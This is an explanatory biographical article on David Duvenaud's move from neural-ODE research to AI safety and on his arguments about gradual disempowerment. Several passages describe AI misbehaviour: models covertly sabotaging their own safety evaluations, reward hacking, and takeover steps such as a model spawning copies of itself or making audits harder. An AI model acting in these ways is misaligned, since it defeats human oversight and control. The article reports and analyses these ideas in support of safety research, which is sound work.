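# David Duvenaud's move from machine learning research to AI safety, and the reasons he has given

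## Duvenaud's earlier research and the dates of the change

David Duvenaud is an associate professor of computer science and statistics at the University of Toronto. Machine learning researchers know him best for neural ordinary differential equations, a neural network design. The paper on it won a best paper award in 2018 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. From June 2023 to October 2024 he was on leave at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, and led a team there on alignment evaluations. According to his biography from MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, he now works mainly on civilisational alignment, or how to keep states and institutions serving human interests once machines can do most of the work.

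Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on their safety. AI safety work aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially very capable future ones. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. When people in AI safety discuss future systems, they usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do.

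It is roughly right to say that Duvenaud moved from capabilities research to AI safety, but the two kinds of work overlapped for years, and the word "capabilities" fits some of his earlier work much better than the rest.

### The research before 2023

According to his CV, last updated in June 2026, Duvenaud co-founded a small company that forecast energy demand and supply for utilities, spent two summers at Google classifying YouTube videos, and wrote a doctoral thesis at Cambridge on building statistical models automatically. After two years at Harvard, he started at Toronto in July 2016. On his homepage, he describes his research from those years as "constructing deep probabilistic models to help predict, explain and design things". A probabilistic model gives a likelihood for each possible outcome instead of a single guess. The things he and his co-authors designed included molecules,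 such as materials for light-emitting diodes.

*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) starts from the residual network, a common kind of neural network that transforms its input in layers. Each layer adds a correction to what it receives, so that h(t+1) = h(t) + f(h(t)). Here h(t), the state, is the list of numbers that represents the input after layer t, and f is a small network whose settings change during training. The paper takes the limit of more layers and smaller steps, where the separate layers are replaced by a differential equation, dh/dt = f(h, t), which gives the rate at which the state changes at each moment. For example, suppose the state is a single number that starts at 1, and f(h) = −0.5h. One residual step gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Two steps of half the size give 0.75 and then 0.5625. Ten steps of a tenth give about 0.599, and the differential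 equation gives about 0.607 at time 1. A standard piece of software called an ODE solver computes that last value numerically to whatever accuracy the user chooses, taking more steps where the problem is hard and fewer where it is easy.

The difficult part was training f, which requires working out how each of its settings affected the final error. An ordinary network stores every layer's output to do this, so its memory use grows with depth. Chen and colleagues instead solved a second differential equation backwards in time and recomputed the states along the way, which keeps memory use constant. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, their network misread 0.42% of the test images, while a residual network with nearly three times as many adjustable settings misread 0.41%. They also reported that the backward calculation needed about half as many evaluations of f as the forward one.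 In 2026 another group traced that result to a bug in the experiment's logging, and the corrected ratio is about 0.8.

The paper describes a simpler calculation for normalising flows as "an unexpected side-benefit", but this result has mattered more since. A normalising flow is a model that turns random noise into data, such as a picture, while tracking how each step stretches or squeezes probability. With separate layers, this tracking requires a determinant, and the computation required generally grows with the cube of the number of dimensions. The continuous version needs only a trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

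Duvenaud, who led the team, made modest claims for all this. In an interview for Synced's *NeurIPS 2018 Best Paper Team* (2018) he named three aims: better probability models, networks that need less computation once trained, and models for data that arrive at irregular times, such as patients' medical records. He conceded that the networks so far took more computation, and described the paper as "just a proof of concept" with mostly toy experiments. A year later he went further in a talk at a workshop where researchers look back at their own papers, *Reflecting on Neural ODEs* (2019). As Analytics India Magazine's *Noted ML Researcher Exposes His Own Paper At NeurIPS, Sets Healthy Precedent* (2019) reported, he told the audience that the team had not tuned the methods it compared itself with and had left claims unsupported. The magazine also passed on a criticism by other researchers, that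 a neural ODE cannot learn even the function f(x) = −x. (The points 1 and −1 would have to change places, and on a line the paths of a differential equation cannot cross.)

### Contact with AI safety before the move

Duvenaud knew people who worked on AI safety long before he joined Anthropic. He lists talks in January 2014 and July 2015 at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied threats to humanity's survival. The talks are weak evidence that he was interested in AI safety, because he gives no titles for them. In July 2015 he also spoke at Google DeepMind, at Microsoft Research and to a robotics group at Oxford, so that month's talk at the institute may have been part of a lecture tour about his usual research.

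The workshops he helped to organise are better evidence. One at NeurIPS in 2016 was about reliable machine learning. The next year's, *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, was about alignment, and Duvenaud organised it with Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and others. The organisers wrote in their announcement that learning systems often "hack" the reward their designers specify, scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. They asked for work on learning complex human preferences, on systems that stay reliable in unforeseen situations, and on users who make mistakes. Another organiser, David Krueger, was one of Duvenaud's co-authors in 2025 on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as machines replace people.

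By his own account, Duvenaud's early attempts at safety research produced very little that anyone could read. Vael Gates, who was interviewing AI researchers about their views of risk, spoke to him on 2 February 2022. In the transcript, Gates's *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022), Duvenaud calls himself "a hanger-on to the AI safety world" and says that his worries are "pretty mainstream among AI safety people". He first estimates that he has spent about 1,000 hours trying to do safety research, then lowers that to 400 or 500. He says that he and his collaborators would identify a problem, demonstrate it in a toy setting, and then find the point too obvious to publish. One such point was that a system which learns people's preferences from their behaviour should not conclude that a driver who crashes wanted to crash. Other researchers then published much the same papers, and he regretted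 having stopped halfway. He told Gates that he could name no concrete contribution he had made to the field.

So he had this concern at least sixteen months before the new job, and the change in 2023 was in how he spent his working time.

### The chronology

Duvenaud gives the following dates for his main posts since he came to Toronto.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| July 2016 to present | University of Toronto, computer science and statistics |
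| November 2016 to December 2019 | Faculty fellow at Element AI, advising on industrial research |
| September 2017 to present | Co-founder and faculty member, Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto |
| December 2019 to June 2023 | Adviser to Radical Ventures, an investment firm, on the technical merits of young machine learning companies |
| 2020 to 2022 | Visiting researcher, Google Brain Toronto |
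| January 2021 to June 2023 | Adviser to Cohere, a company that builds large language models |
| August 2022 to April 2026 | Co-founder, Fable Therapeutics, a drug-design company |
| June 2023 to October 2024 | Team lead, alignment evaluations, Anthropic |
| 2024 to present | Co-chair, Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, Toronto |

The clearest break came in June 2023, when Duvenaud joined Anthropic and gave up both of his remaining advisory roles in the AI industry. He does not say why he ended them, but Anthropic and Cohere sell competing products, which may explain it.

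Public signs of the change came a little earlier. Duvenaud spoke on CBC Radio on 31 March 2023 and on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 3 April about an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. The letter asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI models for at least six months. His CV lists both interviews but not what he said in them. A podcast episode on AI risk followed at the end of May. His research had begun to shift as well. In July 2023, within weeks of starting at Anthropic, he and two co-authors released a paper on what a "nuclear inspector" for AI could check. It describes a method for a developer to prove to an outsider which data had gone into a model. They presumably did most of that work before his move.

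At Anthropic he led five people whose task was to build tests that the company had committed to in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling more dangerous models. In particular, they were to test whether the evaluations themselves could be trusted, since a model that could covertly sabotage its own safety testing would make the results worthless. In 2024 the team and its colleagues published a set of tests of models' ability to do this.

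Duvenaud never resigned his professorship and describes his time at Anthropic as "an extended sabbatical", so his move from machine learning to AI safety was much more a change of subject than a departure from academia. His list of invited talks shows that he spoke mostly to machine learning and applied mathematics groups up to the end of 2022. He lists no talks between January 2023 and July 2024, and from October 2024 the hosts are mostly organisations concerned with AI safety, governance or the long-term future.

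Duvenaud continued much of his earlier work despite the move to safety. He had co-founded Fable Therapeutics ten months before he joined Anthropic, and he remained involved until April 2026, advising it on using generative models to design drugs. He says one resulting candidate is in clinical trials. In 2023 he co-wrote a paper on modelling electrons in molecules with less computation. In 2024 he co-wrote one on getting language models to make numerical predictions from a mixture of data and plain text, and another on training a model to measure its own uncertainty. These appeared alongside safety papers on flattery by chatbots and on ways to defeat their safeguards. He still builds models. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in January 2026, he described training language models only on old texts to test forecasting methods, and admitted that he feared "spending time on fun technical problems instead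 of the problems that matter".

### Whether the earlier work was capabilities research

Most of Duvenaud's earlier work was capabilities research, broadly defined, because better probability models and faster ways to train networks make AI systems able to do more. The clearest example is a 2021 paper on pre-training, the long first phase in which a large model learns from general data. Duvenaud and his co-authors found a way to automatically tune thousands of the settings that govern this phase, and tried it on protein data and heart recordings. Other papers don't fit the label well. Two were about explaining the outputs of machine learning models, and one from 2020 reported that a new way of training image classifiers made them more robust to attack and better at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

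People who worry about AGI often use "capabilities research" in a narrower sense, to mean work that brings AGI closer. Duvenaud has a defence against the charge of doing such work, and he gave it before he changed careers. He told Gates in February 2022 that someone trying as hard as possible to build AGI would not work in his area, but would join a large organisation and run enormous experiments all day. He expected his own research to lead to better simulations, of the weather for example. He had chosen the area partly because it was "a really fun niche" in which a few people could get an idea working without an engineering effort on the scale of DeepMind's or OpenAI's. The published transcript omits the name of the area, but his papers and the workshop he co-organised that year suggest it was neural networks built on differential equations.

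Duvenaud himself had given some reason for caution about this defence a few sentences earlier, when he said that many academics have flimsy stories about why their niche matters and that he might still be telling himself one.

He has been right about language models. In TWIML AI's *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations with David Duvenaud* (2020), he and the host discussed whether differential equations might replace "the backbone" of existing neural networks. They did not, and the large language models that now drive most concern about AGI still stack separate layers. He was too modest about images and video. Later in 2022 other researchers published flow matching, in which a network learns the velocity that carries random noise towards finished data. *Symmetrical Flow Matching* (2025) describes the resulting model as a neural ODE, and the method as a generalisation of the continuous flows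 from the 2018 paper. It lists uses in image and audio generation, protein modelling and robotics. By July 2026, according to *Parallel Decoding Distillation for Fast Image and Video Generation* (2026), flow matching and diffusion, a closely related method, were the dominant ways to train generators of this kind, and drawing a sample from one meant solving a differential equation. Flow matching builds partly on the earlier work, but it became practical because its inventors removed the need to run the solver during training, which had made the earlier models slow.

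Duvenaud's roles in industry fit less easily with the picture of a man in a pleasant niche. When he spoke to Gates, he had been advising Cohere for a year, a job he describes as helping to direct research on personalising large language models. At Google Brain he contributed to JAX, a programming library that Google uses to train its largest models. This is capabilities research by any definition. It is unclear how much of it he did, since a line or two in a CV could describe a few hours a month or a second job, and his published papers from those years are overwhelmingly on other things.

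In 2023 Duvenaud moved to Anthropic, which is itself one of the biggest companies building large models. He told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic and a start-up he advised both did some good by opposing more reckless competitors, and some harm because they were "doing almost the same thing".

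## The reasons he has given for changing his work

Duvenaud stated some of his motives in February 2022, sixteen months before he joined Anthropic. He gave the others in 2024 and 2025, when he was explaining work he had already chosen. The 2022 statements are the better guide to what he cared about because he had no new job to justify, but he had not yet decided to change his work, so he could not explain that decision.

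### Before the move

When Gates asked what motivated his work, Duvenaud answered that people do not see their own motives very clearly, and that his first was probably status. The question covered all his work, most of which was then ordinary machine learning, so he was not saying that he had taken up AI safety for status. He then said he preferred a university to a company because he enjoyed being asked his opinion about the world, liked being "a bit of a public figure", and did not want an explicit hierarchy above him. He also disliked having to guess from outward signs whether a field was legitimate, and preferred to understand it for himself. Later he said that perhaps most people care less than he does about being useful.

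Duvenaud spent time around AI safety because of the people. He told Gates that a few of them had raised his expectations of what a human life can look like, which had happened to him only a couple of times. Their honesty with themselves impressed him most. They thought hard about what kind of life a choice would give them, and tried not to invent excuses for doing what they already wanted. Duvenaud did not claim that this was easy, or that he pushed very hard for it in his own life. But he had seen people "wreck their lives" by deciding that they wanted whatever was socially acceptable to want.

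When Gates asked whether Duvenaud had done anything in his work to address the risks, he said he was "a little ashamed" of the answer, which was the 400 or 500 hours and the abandoned papers. He did not say in the interview that this unfinished work made him want a job devoted entirely to safety research, though it could well be a reason to want one. Nor did he sound as if he was about to change jobs. Asked what policymakers and the media should be doing, he said that he liked how AI safety was going and could think of no concrete action to take.

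He had already changed direction once before moving to AI safety. As a young researcher he read E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory*, which argues that one set of rules can handle all reasoning under uncertainty, and came to believe that the field was unfairly neglecting this approach. He then moved "reluctantly" to deep learning because it worked so well, even though he found it intellectually unsatisfying. He concluded that people who have a principled reason to use a method can very easily fool themselves about whether the work is a good idea.

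Before Duvenaud joined Anthropic, Gates asked him which safety research excited him most, and he named the practical kind that Anthropic was doing. He described researchers taking a real language model or another learning system, training it on a simulated task, and checking whether it still behaves acceptably when it has to do something slightly new. He expected this to fall short in the end, because researchers never directly observe what people want, and people can be mistaken about it or unable to put it into words. Still, he called it "the least unsatisfying approach" he could think of, at a time when he had no stake in favoring Anthropic's work.

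### Joining and leaving Anthropic

When Duvenaud joined Anthropic, he temporarily gave up the independence he had told Gates he valued. It is unclear what persuaded him. The Gates interview came too early to explain the decision, and in his later forum comments he discusses the work but not why he took the job.

He has talked about the decision in public. The Doom Debates podcast episode *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)* (2025) includes 33 minutes on joining Anthropic and his concerns about safety. "P(Doom)" refers to his estimated probability of a disastrous outcome from AI. A shorter chapter covers the "Hamming question", named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, which asks whether one is working on the most important problem. The episode's notes list these topics without his answers. Just before the move, he discussed AI risk with the philosopher Agnes Callard and the economist Robin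 Hanson on their podcast, *Minds Almost Meeting*, in an episode released on 31 May 2023. Its listing also gives only the subject. Two later interviews, The Trajectory's *What are Humans Even Good For in Five Years?* (2025) and the Existential Hope Podcast's *David Duvenaud on the Cruxes and Possibilities of Post AGI Futures*, have published descriptions about life after AGI that do not mention why he changed his work. None of this written material identifies what prompted the change.

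Duvenaud already thought AGI might arrive during his career when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Nine months earlier, he had told Gates that in five or ten years expensive AI systems would probably do some intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well. He expected everything to change quickly five or ten years after that, though he allowed that it might take a decade or two longer. Given the timing of his move, ChatGPT may have made the matter more urgent for him, but this is speculation.

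Duvenaud's reasons for thinking the work at Anthropic was worth doing are clearer. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, he answered questions about the sabotage tests his team published in 2024. He expected a kind of crisis in which an AI company could not be confident that its new model was harmless and could deploy it safely only with very expensive oversight, while its competitors were going to deploy something similar anyway. He called the extra cost a "safety tax", and feared that companies would find it too high to pay.

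Good tests could reduce this cost by helping a company find the least expensive precautions that would be enough. Duvenaud also thought that the tests would encourage people to look for failures, that an alarming demonstration could help governments coordinate on regulation, and that companies would be forced to think through how they deployed their models and how far they trusted them. He was defending his own team's work, so one would expect him to make a good case for it. His view that competition between companies was a large part of the problem is more revealing. A competitor can still be reckless even if testing makes caution cheaper, and much of what Duvenaud has written since leaving is about this kind of competition.

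He may have left because his sabbatical was over. Professors normally go back to their universities afterwards, so his return to Toronto is not evidence of a quarrel with the company.

Two of Duvenaud's remarks to 80,000 Hours help to explain why a university suits his current work. He said that tenure allows him to work on "some crazy direction" that most people disagree with and in which he may have no particular expertise. He also thought that slow, society-wide harms were beyond the scope of any one company. Companies' safety commitments deal with sudden catastrophes, and he did not see what a company was supposed to do if, for example, everyone had an AI girlfriend or boyfriend, though he thought companies could monitor such changes and publish what they found. He gave the interview on 21 August 2025, ten months after leaving Anthropic, so he may have been describing advantages he had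 found since returning to a university more than his reasons for returning.

### From testing models to civilisational alignment

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he "got started on this whole journey" partly by asking people at different AI labs how an aligned AGI, if a company built one, would end up running a country or the world. It seemed to him that the government would ask for a version that never refused its orders, and that the company would have to supply one. Alignment research might then succeed in making AI systems obedient but leave most people with no say over whom the systems obeyed.

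In early 2025, Duvenaud wrote in a LessWrong comment, apparently in reply to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that over the previous two years he had asked many people at the major labs, including founders, for any details of a good future after AGI. These conversations would have begun at roughly the time he joined Anthropic. He wrote that almost no one had thought about the question as carefully as the person he was replying to, and that most had clearly not thought about it much. If anyone had more of a plan than to solve alignment and avoid an arms race, he had not heard of it.

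The closest thing to a plan he had found was a checklist by Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. It listed what a company in Anthropic's position would need to get right for very capable AI to turn out well. Duvenaud called it "exactly the sort of thing I was hoping for". But Bowman wrote almost nothing in it about power, the state or the role of people after AGI, which Duvenaud has since focused on. Duvenaud also asked for further reading on how things might go well, so he had not entirely given up on finding a better answer.

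This comment is better evidence than the podcast because he wrote it at the end of the two years it describes. It is still one person's summary of private conversations, and he does not say how many people he asked or exactly what they replied. He had also just co-written a paper arguing that the problem deserved more attention, which gave him some incentive to conclude that others had neglected it. By August he was describing the same people a little more kindly. He told 80,000 Hours that some were dismissive, but many agreed that the problem was huge and could not see how a single company would deal with it. The two accounts are compatible, since people can take a problem seriously without having a plan for it.

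Duvenaud had the underlying worry before these conversations. In February 2022 he told Gates that he sometimes wondered why AI safety people did not talk more about "runaway governments", and that he expected machines to push most people to the margins of the economy. He seems to have learned at the labs that the people closest to the technology were not going to solve this problem for him.

In another LessWrong comment, Duvenaud wrote that research on the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to turn on its developers, still had too little funding, so he did not change subject because he thought the earlier work was finished. He called gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready as a discipline", meaning that it had fewer well-defined projects for a funder to support. He also allowed that it might be part of the alignment problem, since an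 AI system aligned to one person or organisation would naturally start working on the problem for them. The case for his second change therefore rests on how few people were working on the subject. He was less sure that it was a separate problem or that anyone knew how to make progress on it.

In some of his work since then, he has tried to get more people to think about it. On 14 July 2025 he and his colleagues held a workshop on "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria", or the lasting arrangements that a society might settle into after AGI. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he argues that people should ask difficult questions about this now and ground their speculation in evidence.

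### Interest, company and status

Duvenaud has mentioned several less high-minded motives, which explain some of his decisions better than others. He told Gates that his choice of subject was "almost a lifestyle issue". Enjoyment explains his earlier research well, but it is a poor explanation for why he gave up much of that work. In 2025 he still described himself as someone who "just loves to build", and he suggested that people rarely discuss not building AGI because the idea is no fun and puts them outside the "cool kids club". However, he likes being asked his opinion about the world, so he might enjoy writing about the future of the state.

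The wish for good company fits the move to Anthropic much better. In 2022 he wanted to spend time with the people in AI safety and to "be part of this project", and Anthropic employed many of them. This motive is hard to separate from his concern about AI, because he admired these people partly for how seriously they thought about the future. It explains his return to Toronto less well. By his own account, the colleagues who take AGI seriously have mostly left for the labs, and those who remain in machine learning tend to dismiss the idea.

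Status is the hardest of these motives to rule out. Duvenaud predicted in 2022 that AI safety would probably become a high-status field, and called that "the beginning of the end" because people who come for the status let a field drift. Fourteen months later he was on *Newsnight* talking about AI, and two months after that he was working on safety full time. By his own theory, that was about when one should start to be suspicious of people entering the field. But he had already helped to organise a workshop on alignment in 2017, when the subject probably did little for a machine learning professor's reputation.

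## What he fears from advanced AI, and the main objections

Duvenaud thinks people could lose control of the future in two ways. One is acute loss of control, in which misaligned AI systems escape or take over quickly. The other is gradual disempowerment, as machines replace people in the economy, culture and the state. He wrote in *Will AI make us obsolete?* (2025) that the gradual version doesn't require machines to plot and happens "by default" if AI and robotics keep improving.

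Duvenaud worked on the acute problem at Anthropic and still worries about it. In LessWrong comments, he suggested that the decisive steps of a takeover might "look relatively innocent at the time". For example, a model might get people used to letting it start copies of itself and delegate work to those copies, or propose a way of running a project that makes later audits harder.

In the future he considers most likely, the slow process comes first and a fast takeover completes it. He told 80,000 Hours that people would probably lose touch with the state for a while, perhaps until machines did much of the military's work, and that a coup or a failure of alignment would follow. Today, if someone announces on the radio that he is the new president, people can phone soldiers they know to check. Coup plotters also have to win over many officers. With a robot army, they would only need to control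 the software, and outsiders would struggle to tell who did. On this view, the slow process is dangerous even if it stops partway, because it makes a fast takeover easier.

### The slow argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which Duvenaud co-wrote, makes the stronger claim that people could permanently lose control without any takeover. It gives two reasons why economies and states serve people fairly well today. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. The paper argues that this dependence does more than voting to keep these systems serving people, and that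 people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that citizens have little real control over their states, even in the West, and that Western states have treated people well for 200 or 300 years because free and educated citizens produced the most growth. He cites an example from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In Prussia in the 1700s, the elite reluctantly educated large numbers of men because armies with muskets needed educated soldiers. Duvenaud fears that once AI makes citizens less useful to the state, governments will have less reason to educate them or treat them well.

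The best present-day evidence comes from rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments can ignore their people, and that a state funded by taxes from AI companies could do the same. Duvenaud's example is Saudi Arabia, but he also mentions Norway, where a strong democratic government shared out the oil money. Norway shows that good institutions can survive a windfall, but it is limited evidence about AI because the country still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals, offices and army.

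AI could remove that need too. Calculators do arithmetic, but people still decide what to calculate. A sufficiently capable AI system could do both. It could also replace soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders and whose families live among the people they would have to suppress.

People might see all this coming and prefer to keep humans in charge, but Duvenaud argues that competition would put them at a disadvantage. Once machines perform surgery better than humans, a hospital that insists on a human surgeon risks its patients' lives. He expects states that let their citizens take a meaningful part in government to fall behind in the same way. That prediction is much less certain than the point about surgeons. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to force a government to take away its people's freedoms. At the workshop Duvenaud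 helped to organise in July 2025, one speaker argued that competition between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Someone else replied with a game-theoretic model in which two rival powers reach a stable arrangement and still spend a lot on welfare.

By this stage citizens would have little to bargain with. A strike achieves nothing if nobody needs the strikers, and police with good enough AI could stop a protest before it started. Duvenaud pointed to the Canadian truckers who parked in the capital and honked for weeks over a vaccine requirement, and said that in future nobody will have a big truck. He also expects unemployed people on a state income to become something like full-time activists, since lobbying for a larger payment would be their only way to get richer, and he thinks governments would restrict their freedoms to keep order. Kulveit and colleagues point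 out that paying everyone an income would also give the state economic power over people just as they were losing their influence over the state.

Duvenaud thinks the early part of this might be very pleasant for the average person, with cheap goods, excellent services and luxury apartments. He sees no particular pressure to take more away from people until the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy runs short. A family living on an acre of land might then look "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run perhaps millions of virtual beings whom others found more deserving.

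Some of the pressure might come from people. In August 2025 OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o, but so many users had formed intense relationships with it that the company backed down. Duvenaud took this as an early sign that people will campaign for resources for AI systems. He conceded that the episode was not an example of disempowerment, since the users got what they wanted.

### What he already believed in 2022 and 2023

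Duvenaud held much of this view before he worked on safety full time. In February 2022 he told Gates that most people would end up on the margins of the economy. He expected this to happen even before machines surpassed the best humans, because the incentive to replace "unruly, and messy, and unreliable" workers was so strong. He thought that anyone who stopped being useful would eventually lose power, and that by the time people saw the danger, the economy would depend too heavily on the machines for anyone to switch them off.

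His favourite analogy was that primates had produced a species slightly smarter than themselves and slightly unaligned with them, and now nothing a monkey does can affect whether people build it a nice zoo or use its jungle for something else.

His view of government has changed more. In 2022 he feared a permanent dictatorship like North Korea's, with or without AI. He thought incompetence had so far brought such regimes down and that AI would make control easier. By 2025 he was less concerned about one party seizing and keeping power, because he expected competition to force any party to disempower the population. He also sounded more cheerful in 2022, when he described a future in which many people stayed in their rooms with great video games and better drugs. When Gates asked how good this was, he called it "pretty optimistic", since so many jobs today are terrible.

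In the rough timeline he gave Gates, expensive AI systems would begin to do useful intellectual work between 2027 and 2032. The rapid change would come between 2032 and 2042, once the computing power running AI was comparable to the brains of the 10,000 most influential people. But he called this the mode of a log-normal distribution, meaning the most likely date on a curve with a long tail of later ones, and said it would probably take 10 or 20 years longer. That moves his estimate to between about 2042 and 2062.

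Duvenaud was already making the argument about competition by late 2023, when he was at Anthropic. In Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), a profile of his colleague Geoffrey Hinton, he said that countries and companies would have to adopt AI or fall behind, and would soon let it decide how to run a business or fight a war. He said people would "gradually get squeezed out" of the parts of civilisation that matter. The 2025 paper added an account of how failures in the economy, the state and culture would make one another worse. Duvenaud credits the part about culture to his co-author Jan Kulveit.

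### His p(doom)

Doom Debates put Duvenaud's p(doom) at 85% in the title of its 18 April 2025 episode. The episode's written notes do not define doom, so the number is hard to interpret.

Four months later he told 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of doom at 70 to 80%, defining doom as the destruction of almost everything he values by 2100. This could happen without everyone dying, for example if people survived only as poor digital copies that nobody ever ran. He may have defined doom differently in April, so the lower figure is not good evidence that he had become more hopeful. Wiblin had asked him to divide the risk between acute and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave only the total.

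He said his p(doom) would be only 5 or 10% if he counted a future full of flourishing non-human beings as a good one. That remaining risk is mostly that some stable world power locks in the wrong values. The other 60 to 75 percentage points come from futures in which competition replaces people with something else. Someone who agreed with all his forecasts but was happy for the replacements to inherit the world could therefore report a p(doom) of 5%. Duvenaud is not happy with that outcome, partly because he counts the death of his family and most of humanity as close to doom, whatever comes afterwards.

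Both figures also depend on his guess that competition will defeat any attempt at global control. Wiblin had the opposite intuition. Duvenaud said his own was very weak and that nobody should take his answer on this point very seriously. He also said a technical fix could lower his p(doom) substantially. He would like everyone to have an open-source AI system that really served them but could not help with terrorism. A large part of his pessimism comes from his fear that governments will control AI too tightly.

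### Jobs and property

Many economists would dispute the claim that people would become unemployable. The principle of comparative advantage says that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or sort 10 parcels, and a person can write one report or sort one parcel. The machine gives up ten reports for each parcel it sorts, while the person gives up only one. Both gain if the person sorts parcels and the machine gives the person, say, five reports for each.

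Duvenaud accepts the principle but thinks the time and effort of dealing with people could cancel the gain. In this example the machine needs six minutes to sort a parcel, so if checking the person's work also takes six minutes, the machine might as well do the job itself. He compares future workers to 12-year-olds, whom sensible employers would not want even at a dollar an hour. The principle also doesn't guarantee that the wage is enough to live on. Wiblin expected that machines would eventually do the work for less than it costs to feed a person, and Duvenaud agreed.

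People might not need wages if they owned the machines. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1% of the world's output, a share that would fall as the economy grew. Wiblin added that the Earth holds a negligible part of the solar system's resources, so AI systems would have little reason to fight over it.

Duvenaud answered with the example of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He also asked who would make the agreement to leave people their share. A single government might protect a forest next to a growing city, but without one, somebody living nearby eventually wants the land. He offered these only as reasons to think that people's property would be insecure, and admitted that he has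 no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not go on collecting a small income forever.

### Whether aligned AI would solve the problem

Duvenaud has responded most to an objection from Ryan Greenblatt on LessWrong. Greenblatt doubted that gradual disempowerment was plausible if developers could align each AI system with its user's intentions at little extra cost. He argued that people could ask their systems what was going to happen to them, and would do something else if the answer was that they would lose all their power.

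Greenblatt did not think this required much cooperation. Shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their power, and with good advice their selfishness should be enough to keep some humans in control. He accepted that a few people might seize power from everyone else and that many might die in conflicts along the way, but he denied that humans would lose power altogether.

Duvenaud called this an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed, and agreed that aligned AI might be enough. If avoiding a race to the bottom takes little sacrifice, he wrote, "we might be fine", but if it takes a great deal, people could end up in one even though they understood exactly what was happening. In another comment he said he thinks the disagreement depends on whether collective action problems become easier or harder to solve when everyone grows smarter at the same time, and he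 was not certain of the answer. He imagined several small states in an arms race, each with an AGI as its diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make binding threats first, while the states with weaker diplomats refused any complicated deal for fear of being cheated.

He also revised his analogy so that the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely take their side, and some of the monkeys own index funds. The monkeys still lose their forest, because the humans who work only for themselves grow richer and bid up the price of land until the monkeys have to sell.

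Duvenaud has some evidence that people can understand a danger and still fail to cooperate. He told 80,000 Hours that several leaders of AI companies believed AI could destroy humanity, and that each responded by starting another company to compete with the rest. But they had no superhuman advisers or reliable way to enforce an agreement, and better AI might provide both.

A clear answer to Duvenaud's question would not fully settle the matter, because Greenblatt's argument relies more on selfishness than on cooperation. One of the paper's authors replied that most AI systems will work for companies and governments, which serve people less faithfully than they seem to. Duvenaud gave the example of a government whose factions fight over the instructions for its AGI. The AGI ends up with muddled directives and pursues the growth of some power structure, leaving everyone else permanently marginalized.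 Greenblatt agreed that aligning AI to a target like that could be an existential problem.

Duvenaud also doubts that most people will get an AI system that is fully on their side. Governments have good reasons to stop AI from helping terrorists, and he expects them to also stop it from helping people organise against the government. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether a few humans would stay in control. That matters a great deal for the long-term future, but their staying in control would be little comfort to everyone else. Duvenaud said he would be very afraid of a human dictator who did not need human citizens.

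### Whether there would be time to respond

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people stage coups, made a different argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). A sudden takeover may leave no time to respond, but a slow process lets people watch the problem develop, understand it better and use powerful AI to deal with it. Davidson sees this as a good reason to expect later work on the problem to be more productive than work now.

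Its weakness is that people may not recognise the problem. For example, it may be unclear whether politicians who rely on AI advice are getting better at their jobs or handing them over to AI. Duvenaud compared people to a turkey that takes each daily meal as evidence that the farmer is on its side. He also expects people's influence to fall while their ability to coordinate improves, so the outcome depends on which happens faster.

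*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and another scenario of slow decline, and points out that such accounts assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment might instead cause enough disorder to halt AI development for a time. This is a bigger problem for *Gradual Disempowerment* than for Duvenaud's own forecast, in which the slow process only has to go part of the way before something faster takes over. Duvenaud himself has said that a good objection to the slow scenario would be that events are likely to move faster.

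### Sharing the future with AI systems

Some people accept the forecast but do not think the outcome would be so bad. AI systems may come to have experiences and preferences, and humans who kept control might mistreat them forever. People a thousand years ago would have been wrong to fix their morals permanently, and perhaps people today would be too. One commenter on LessWrong proposed recognising sophisticated AI systems as people, in which case gradually sharing control with them might be acceptable.

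Duvenaud asked whether this was "advance capitulation" to whoever takes over, and if so, "can I have all your stuff?" Anyone can approve of a takeover by deciding to value whoever wins, but he wanted to know whether the winners would care about us.

In a more careful answer to 80,000 Hours, he said he takes the suffering of machines seriously and thinks companies have strong incentives to ignore it. But he expects competition to select for growth, and thinks it would be a coincidence if the beings that grew fastest were also the kindest. The fastest-growing ones might well mistreat other AI systems. He called moral progress an optical illusion. When people judge by their own standards, the past looks worse the further back they go, and the future will also look worse as it moves away from those standards.

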